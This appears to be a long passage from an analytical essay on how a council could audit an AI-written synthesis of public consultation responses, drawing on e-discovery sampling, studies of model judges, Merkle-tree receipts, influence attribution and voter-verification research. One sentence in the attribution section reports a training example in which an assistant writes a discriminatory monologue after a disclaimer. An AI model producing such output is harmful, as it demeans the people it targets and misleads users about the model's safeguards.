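The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) required such a sample in a dispute over the price of a drug for infants with seizures. The parties had agreed to search by keyword but not on what to do afterwards. The court ordered each side to sample its null set (the documents its keywords did not match) at 95% confidence with a 2% margin of error, hand over any relevant documents it found, and then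 discuss with the other side whether to add search terms.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the sample size for this standard as 2,399 and describes the profession as having an "odd fixation" with that number. The number comes from the textbook formula for opinion polls, 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400. A two-point margin works for a poll in which the candidates each have about half the vote, but it is too wide to be much use for documents that make up a fraction of 1% of the file. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes stating sample sizes this way because it makes the estimates sound more precise than they are, especially estimates of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found.

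A low elusion rate can still leave many relevant documents missed. In a patent case about neck fans, the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had set aside and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. By the time of the court-appointed expert Philip Favro's July 2023 ruling, the set-aside documents had grown to 662,502, and he pointed out that the rate implied about 530 missed documents (Favro, in *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*). That is about ten times the 54 documents that the company's repeated search had just produced. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

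The other side then proposed one new search term, which combined words for the product with two people's names. It found 28 documents, all relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro therefore doubted the elusion test, called the low rate potentially "misleading", and ordered the company to review the results of a further search. He was right to order the search, but the sample wasn't faulty, since a random sample of 2,397 documents would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. Someone who knew which names mattered found them with one search, and a resident who knows the flood plain could similarly find submissions that a random sample of a consultation had missed.

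In both Illinois cases, the party that had set the documents aside also judged the sample. ACEDS, an association of legal discovery specialists, describes a stricter protocol that a court approved in an antitrust case about chicken. It mixes 500 documents that a reviewer had marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed, and a human expert judges them all without knowing which is which. An auditor could mix submissions in the same way, so that readers wouldn't know which ones the council's staff believed the synthesis had covered. To measure how often readers overlook a gap, the auditor could also delete a few points from some copies of the synthesis and see whether readers notice that the matching submissions are no longer covered.

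### Starting from the claims

Coverage stays at 100% if the council adds the invented compromise over drains and noise barriers to a complete text. A council could also get full coverage by listing every point anyone made without indicating which were common.

The reverse check starts from the synthesis. The auditor splits it into separate claims, picks some at random, and looks for submissions that support each one. Confirming that a claim has no support could require reading all 10,000 submissions, so the council should have to name its sources for the auditor to read. If it can't name any, the claim fails.

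Sampling saves less work when auditors check the claims in a short summary. A 700-word summary may contain only about 40 claims, and if two are invented, a random sample of ten will miss both 56% of the time. Auditors might as well check all 40. Sampling is better suited to a long report with hundreds of claims, though the auditor should check every claim a minister is likely to quote.

To check a claim that depends on a count, such as "most residents oppose the road", the auditor can use the election method directly, by reading randomly chosen submissions until the evidence for a majority is strong enough.

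### What DeliberationBank measured

Every version of this audit needs someone to judge whether a text reflects an opinion. The largest test of whether models can make that judgement is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the October 2025 study that also found no consistent advantage for any position in the comment order.

The researchers asked 3,000 Americans for their opinions, with 300 answering each of ten questions on topics such as tipping, tariffs and the influence of AI on their lives. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, rated one summary from 1 to 5, and compared it with another. They judged how well the summary reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers call the collection DeliberationBank.

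General-purpose models then made the same judgements from the same opinions and summaries. A correlation of 1 would mean a model's ratings rose and fell exactly with people's, and 0 would mean no relation. The larger models' ratings of whether a summary reflected a person's perspective had a correlation of about 0.30 to 0.35 with people's, and no model exceeded 0.4 on any measure. In a separate test, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on perspective after seeing five worked examples. A correlation of 0.4 means the model's ratings account for about 16% of the variation in people's.

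The researchers also trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements. It did better on the remaining 900, with a rank correlation of 0.47 on perspective, and took about 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most general models took more than eight. But the correlation fell to 0.20 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, and a council consulting on a bypass would also be asking a new question.

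Two features of the design make these figures hard to apply to an audit. The people who rated the summaries weren't the people whose opinions had gone into them. Someone with a view that none of the original 300 held could rightly give a faithful summary a low score, so the ratings only approximate coverage. Each item also had only one human judgement, so the data can't be used to tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first any better than GPT-5 did. The results are good evidence that the models predicted individual ratings poorly, but not that people would have predicted them better.

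DeliberationJudge scored summaries by 18 models. The models' overall averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to summarise. All 18 models covered minority opinions less well than others. One definition of a minority relied on participants saying whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The other relied on software that picked out answers unlike even the most similar ones, such as one about using AI to help brew kombucha. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%, but the summaries scored lower on covering both.

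Across the ten questions, the average gap was 0.036 for the unusual answers and 0.001 for groups chosen at random. On tariffs, the gap for people who believed they were in a minority reached 0.08 with some models. These gaps are small but consistent, and they come from DeliberationJudge's scores rather than from human ratings. If DeliberationJudge tends to score unusual wording low, its scores would show a gap even for a summary that covered everyone equally, and the comparison with random groups doesn't rule that out. A few hundred human judgements of minority opinions and the summaries made from them would show whether the summaries really cover those opinions less well.

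The abstract on a Stanford web page for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns of bias from the order of the input, and the introduction to the fuller text also lists this bias among the findings. But the analysis in the appendix found no such bias, and it is the better guide because it includes the data.

### Using a model as the auditor

Having a model compare all 10,000 submissions with the synthesis would remove sampling error, so the group of 56 couldn't be left out by chance. But the margin of error would then depend on the model's mistakes, which nobody could bound without human judgements on the same consultation. Current models may judge better than those in the 2025 study, but a council would still have to show that they do on its own question.

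A model that audits a synthesis has to be accurate on the submissions that the synthesis missed, so high average accuracy isn't enough. A model that overlooked an unusual objection when writing the synthesis may overlook it again when auditing. It could agree with people about 99% of the submissions and be wrong about the 1% that the synthesis missed. Appel and Stark insist that people read the paper ballots themselves, because relying on the voting system's own record amounts to "asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty". Their objection applies here too, most strongly when the same model writes and audits the synthesis.

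A model can still save people a lot of reading if the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Suppose it flags 400 of the 10,000 submissions as possibly missed. People read all 400 and confirm that the synthesis missed 150 of them. They then read a random sample of 299 from the 9,600 that the model didn't flag. If they find no misses in the sample, they can be 95% confident that the synthesis missed fewer than 96 of the 9,600. Adding the 150 confirmed misses gives a total of fewer than 246, or under 2.5% of all submissions, and people have read 699 submissions.

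Lawyers check a document search by sampling the null set, which is the documents the search discarded. Here, people sample the submissions the model did not flag. The resulting bound on how many relevant submissions were missed holds even if the model flagged submissions at random. A bad model would leave more misses among the unflagged submissions, and the sample would probably find some. A good model would also help reviewers find small groups that a random sample of all submissions would likely miss, so the flagged submissions are worth reading even when the sample finds no misses.

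### When the synthesis fails

The only way to check coverage as thoroughly as a full hand count checks an election is for people to read every submission, because a second model's reading would need its own audit. One person reading 10,000 submissions at two minutes each would take about nine weeks, and most ministries could spare that much staff time.

But a hand count produces a new outcome, whereas a full reading produces a list of submissions that the synthesis missed. Somebody still has to decide how to rewrite the text, and the readers would have to check the new version against the submissions too, because it could leave out something else.

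The readers may also disagree about what belongs on the list. Minnesota's officials could not interpret about one vote in 10,000, but the two policy advisers in the early test of Consult agreed on themes only 62% of the time. Assigning themes isn't quite the same as judging coverage, but it seems at least as easy to disagree about whether "Residents raised concerns about water" reflects a page about a flooded cellar and a cancelled insurance policy.

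Overlooking a real gap is a more dangerous reading error than reporting a false one. If readers wrongly mark 10% of reflected submissions as missed, even a perfect synthesis has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 59 draws without a reported miss. These false alarms take up time and may force a full reading, but they don't let a bad synthesis pass. If readers fail to notice one in five missed submissions, however, a clean sample of 59 supports "under 6.25% missed" instead of "under 5%". A council could have two readers judge each submission and count it as missed if either says so, which would catch more gaps but also produce more false alarms.

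The election guarantee applies almost fully to an outcome that people can count, such as whether most residents oppose the bypass. People can label every submission and replace the reported majority with their own count, although a very close result may depend on who did the labelling. The guarantee for coverage is weaker. If a named panel, following published instructions, would judge that the synthesis missed 5% or more of all the submissions, the synthesis has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit. A different panel might judge the same submissions differently, and a larger sample would not settle which panel was right.

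## Whether participants can verify that their own input counted

A resident may care less about how well the synthesis covers all submissions than about whether their own counted. "Your input counted" can mean that the council stored the submission as the resident sent it, that the submission was in the set the council processed, or that it affected the result. A council can easily prove storage and inclusion, but influence is much harder to prove, and voting systems don't try to prove it to individual voters.

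### What voters can check

End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters check an election without trusting the software, the officials or the observers. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-end verifiability*, divide the work into three checks. They write only about elections, so the last column here is an inference:

| Check | Who makes it | Counterpart in a consultation |
|---|---|---|
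| The encrypted vote matches the voter's choice | The voter | The council stored what the resident wrote |
| The encrypted vote is on the public list | The voter, or someone the voter asks | The submission is in the set the council processed |
| The votes on the list add up to the announced result | Anyone | The result follows from the submissions |

Voters can't read their own encrypted votes, so they need a way to catch a machine that encrypts the wrong choice. A voter can have the machine encrypt several ballots, then choose one to cast and have the machine reveal what the others contain. The machine can't predict which ballot the voter will cast, so any wrong encryption could be revealed. A consultation doesn't need this step, because residents can read their own text and keep a copy.

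Voters don't check that their own ballots affected the result. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) distinguishes individual verifiability, which lets a voter check that their ballot was collected, from universal verifiability, which lets anyone check that the outcome matches the collected ballots. When Ana beats Ben by ten votes, removing any one ballot leaves Ana the winner, so no single ballot changed the outcome. Voters instead need to know that their ballot counted the same as every other under the published rule, and a public check of the count establishes this for all ballots at once. A public check also protects secrecy, because officials couldn't show how one ballot moved the total without revealing the vote.

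If a consultation's result is a count of labels, each resident can check the labels on their own submission, and anyone can check the addition. A synthesis written by a model follows no published rule, so a public check of the whole synthesis cannot show that any one submission affected it.

### Fourteen hashes for 11,300 submissions

A hash function is a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short code, called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same hash. (The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 probably don't affect hashes, because one of the post-quantum standards that the companies describe as unaffected is built on them.)

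A council that publishes the hash of a submission commits itself to that text, since any other text would give a different hash. But hashing alone doesn't keep a short text secret, because a neighbour could hash "I oppose the bypass" and look for a match. The resident's device therefore adds a long random number to the text before hashing, and sends both the text and the number to the council.

A Merkle tree combines many such commitments into one. With four submissions, the council calculates:

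H1 = hash(submission 1), and H2, H3 and H4 in the same way

H12 = hash(H1, H2) and H34 = hash(H3, H4)

root = hash(H12, H34)

The council publishes only the root. To check submission 3, its writer gets H4 and H12 from the council. The writer's device calculates H3 from the text and random number, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, and combines H12 with H34 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, submission 3 is in the tree. To fake a match, the council would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

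Each doubling of the number of submissions adds one hash to the proof. Canada's AI consultation had about 11,300 participants. If each had sent one submission, the tree would need 14 levels, because 2^13 = 8,192 is too few and 2^14 = 16,384 is enough. Each participant's proof would then contain 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes.

Merkle trees are more useful with millions of submissions. A council with 11,300 hardly needs one, because it could post all the hashes in a file of about 360 kilobytes and let participants search for their own. If it publishes the responses themselves, as the Canadian government did, participants can look for their own words.

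With either method, the council has to publish the commitment before processing begins, and everyone has to see the same one. Otherwise it could show critics one root and process a file with a different one. If 300 people send the same letter and the hashes contain no random numbers, the council can also store one copy and give all 300 people the same valid proof. Benaloh and colleagues describe a similar trick in voting, in which an authority assigns one pseudonym to several people who are likely to vote alike. Adding a random number from each resident's own device to the hash prevents the council from reusing one proof for identical letters.

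### What a proof of inclusion leaves open

The 14 hashes would still be valid if the council had added 5,000 submissions of its own. Residents can check that their own submission is in the tree, but not who wrote the others. Jamroga and colleagues argue that elections likewise need somebody to confirm that every vote came from a different eligible voter, in addition to the voters' own checks and the public check of the count. An open consultation has no list of eligible people, so finding fraudulent submissions requires a separate audit.

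Including a response in the committed file also doesn't show that a model processed it. Staff could commit to the full file and then give the model a shorter one, or the software could cut off the end of a long batch. If the procedure is repeatable, an auditor can test for these omissions by rerunning it on the committed file. Where a model labels each response separately, a cryptographic proof of the model's calculation could link each label to the committed text for a few cents.

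Even if the model received every word, it may have used none of them.

### Measuring one person's influence

The standard measure of influence is the leave-one-out test. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define it for examples in a model's training data, and it carries over to submissions:

influence of a submission = m(result with all submissions) − m(result without that one)

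Here m is anything measurable about the result, such as the number of people counted as opposing the road. For a count, the test is exact and requires no extra computation, because removing one opponent lowers the total by one.

For a synthesis, m could be whether the text mentions flooding. Two runs on the same submissions can differ, so the auditor has to compare how often flooding appears over many runs with the submission and many without it. Suppose it appears in 50% of summaries with a certain resident's submission and in 49.9% without it. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that difference takes about 3.9 million runs of each version. One participant among 11,300 will usually have an effect about this small or smaller, unless they raised a point that nobody else did. If a proposal appears in nine out of ten summaries with its only supporter's submission and never without it,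 a few runs of each version will show the effect.

A result of zero doesn't mean the council ignored anyone. Suppose 40 residents reject the bypass even with better drains, and the summary includes their objection as long as at least 20 people make it. Removing any one of the 40 wouldn't change the summary, so each has an influence of zero, but removing all 40 would delete the objection.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this result. It credits each submission with the change it causes when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the submissions one at a time. In the example, the objection enters the summary when the 20th objector is added. Each of the 40 objectors is 20th in an equal share of the orders, so each gets 1/40 of the credit.

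*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies the method to summaries of eight product reviews at a time. Calculating exact values for eight documents requires a summary of each of the 2^8 = 256 possible selections. For 40 documents there are about a trillion selections, so the paper reduces the computation by treating similar documents as a group. It also tests rules that need less computation against the Shapley values. Giving every document equal credit was off by more than 150% on average, and dividing credit by relevance was off by more than 30%.

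An official can also consider a point carefully and change nothing. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) cites a study by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they made no responsive change to the rule's text. Some of those agencies may have ignored the comments they cited, and others presumably had good reasons for rejecting them, but a measure of influence can't distinguish between the two.

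### The closest passage

Councils could send each resident the sentence in the synthesis that is most similar to what they wrote, with a link for complaints. De and colleagues already calculate a similarity score for each participant in their audit of deliberative panels. Someone who wrote about a flooded cellar and received a sentence about parking would know that the synthesis had probably missed their point.

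A close match doesn't show that the submission caused the passage. A resident could write a letter about drainage the day after the council published its summary, and the software would find an equally close passage for it. A statement and its opposite can also have nearly identical embeddings, so "your closest passage" may contradict what the resident wrote.

Research on training data shows how far similarity and influence can diverge. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of finding the training examples behind the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Another model judged the examples found by similarity search more relevant than those found by an older influence method (2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale). But when the researchers trained the original model for one more step on each method's examples, those from the similarity search raised the probability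 of the answer only about a quarter as much.

In one case, both influence methods that Li and colleagues tested ranked the same training example first for many sensitive questions, including one about legal negligence. In the example, an assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes a discriminatory monologue, which had little in common with the questions. The similarity search didn't find the example, because the model had apparently learned a habit from it rather than a topic.

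### From a statement to a model's behaviour

When an AI developer trains a model on public input, participants may want to know whether their words changed how the model behaves. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, readers can use the published table of merges to trace most of the public's statements to one of the 75 principles that the grader model applied during training. But if staff had merged three statements against racism into one principle, deleting one of the statements would probably have left the principle in place. The model would then have been trained on the same principles without that statement, so its writer's leave-one-out influence would be zero.

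If a statement was the only source of a principle, the direct test of whether it counted is to train the model again without that principle. One extra run isn't enough because training twice on identical data can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on 1,024 passages of text, then trained it again without each of 50 chosen passages. They repeated this with 50 different seeds, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. The same design for 75 principles would take 50 × 76 = 3,800 runs, far too many for a commercial chatbot.

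Attribution methods estimate the effect without retraining. Roughly, they calculate the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights and compare it with the direction that would make a given answer more likely. Li and colleagues made this practical for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million training examples. They also used their 2,550 runs to check the estimates against real leave-one-out effects, though only on the small model. The correlation between the estimated and actual rankings of the 50 passages was about 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the older method. A correlation of 0.40 is useful for finding suspicious training data but much too weak for telling one participant that their words mattered.

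Attribution estimates get worse when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When one document stated each fact, TRAK, a well-known attribution method, found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, it found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

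Part of the trouble is that the usual calculation gives little weight to words the model already predicts with confidence. It multiplies each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. At p = 0.99, only 1% of the contribution remains, even if the word states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its highest-scoring words instead of an average over all of them. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. These tests covered only one-word answers, and the researchers still advise caution in using attribution to assign credit.

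Public input is repetitive, which makes it hard for these methods to handle. Training on a constitution is harder still, because the model learns from the grader's choices between answers and is never trained on the participants' words. Neither team tested that kind of training. A developer could record which principle the grader applied to each choice, remove all the choices made under one principle, and retrain a few times. This could plausibly show that the principle changed the model's behaviour, but it would show an individual participant's influence only if the principle came from that person alone.

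### Whether people check

Participants' checks produce evidence only if people make them, and most voters don't check their ballots carefully. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters didn't look at their machine-printed ballot. The others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballot had 18 contests.

The finding that only 7% of voters notice a planted error comes from Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* In 2019 they set up a mock polling place in two Michigan libraries, with real voting machines that changed one vote on every printed ballot. They also tried several ways of getting the 241 participants to check:

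| What the poll workers did | Participants | Examined the ballot | Reported the error to a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Put up a sign | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Said, after printing, that the paper was the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Asked, after printing, whether voters had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| Asked the same of people voting from a list of candidates | 21 | 95% | 86% |

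People can check printed ballots accurately when they have to. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), participants who were required to compare printed ballots with the list they had voted from made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. The groups were small, but the list clearly helped, since it gave people something to compare the ballot with.

These results are less discouraging for storage and inclusion than for the synthesis. A computer can compare hashes, so the device that sent a submission could fetch the proof a week later and alert its owner only if something was wrong. The owner wouldn't have to remember to check or read anything carefully. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) argues that the average voter won't understand cryptographic checks and may trust the result less because of them. Benaloh and colleagues propose letting people choose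 checking software from any source they trust, such as a newspaper or a campaign group. The mathematics would be no easier to follow, but residents wouldn't have to rely on the council's own program.

Residents have to read the synthesis themselves to judge whether it reflects what they meant, because no program can reliably decide this for them. The voting studies suggest that few will read it carefully unless the council puts each resident's own words next to the relevant passage.

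A small number of checks can still expose missing submissions. Suppose the council deletes the 40 objections to the road and each writer has a 7% chance of checking. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.93^40, or about 95%. This assumes that the council can't predict who will check. If it deleted only letters from people without internet access, perhaps nobody would notice.

An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that every submission was counted. Jamroga and colleagues point out that voters' checks give the public evidence only if the public knows how many people checked and how well, and would learn of any errors they found. The council could publish the number of successful checks. Surveying a random sample of people from its own file wouldn't reveal omissions, because the file lists only people whose submissions were included. Auditors could instead send test submissions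 that look like any others, much as Benaloh and colleagues suggest testing voting systems with dummy votes. If the council were losing 3% of submissions, it would lose at least one of 100 test submissions about 95% of the time. The auditors would identify and remove the tests after the council had published its commitment.

### What a participant who finds an error can prove

A resident whose submission is missing needs evidence that they sent it. The council's server can return a receipt with the submission's hash, the time and a digital signature, which only the council can produce but anyone can check. If the resident shows a signed receipt, the council has to supply the 14 hashes that link the submission's hash to the published root. If it can't, anyone can see that it accepted the submission and left it out.

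The signature also protects the council from people who falsely claim that it lost their submissions. But Benaloh and colleagues warn that a voting system could be rigged to print invalid signatures on the receipts of votes it will discard. The resident's device should therefore check the signature at once and treat a missing or invalid one as a failed submission. Even then, the resident can't easily prove that the bad receipt came from the council.

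In the Michigan experiment's exit survey, 44 people reported a change to their ballot, and five of them thought they might have made the mistake themselves. A resident with a saved copy and a signed receipt can check what they submitted. If the council has altered the text, the resident can reveal the original and its random number, and anyone can confirm that they match the receipt. The same evidence can expose a wrong label, if readers agree on what the text means. But if a campaign's writing tool inserted an objection before the submission left the resident's device, the receipt will match the altered text.

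A resident who says that the synthesis ignores their view can prove only that the council had the submission.

### Receipts and pressure

A participant who can show a journalist proof of their input can also be pressured to show it to an employer. A company that wants the bypass could tell its staff to support it and ask for their receipts, or a campaign could pay for each submission that says what it wants. For elections, *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device* (2023) quotes a standard that allows voters to verify their own votes only if there are adequate safeguards against coercion and vote buying. In *Intelligo ut Confido*, Zollinger, Rønne and colleagues (2024) tested one such safeguard with 300 people, using a voting system called Selene. Selene gives each voter a tracking number only after it has published the votes, so a voter under pressure can show a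 number that belongs to somebody else's vote.

A council could reduce the danger by having the resident's device delete the random number once it has sent the submission. The hash on the receipt would still prove inclusion, but nobody could use it to confirm what the resident had written. The resident would also be unable to prove that the council had changed the text or mislabelled it.

In an ordinary consultation, residents are probably better off keeping their receipt number. Their submissions were never as secret as a ballot, and an employer can already ask for a copy or watch them type. Where participants vote on statements and the result is binding, a receipt that proves how someone voted would make votes easier to sell, so the organisers should accept weaker proof that votes were counted.
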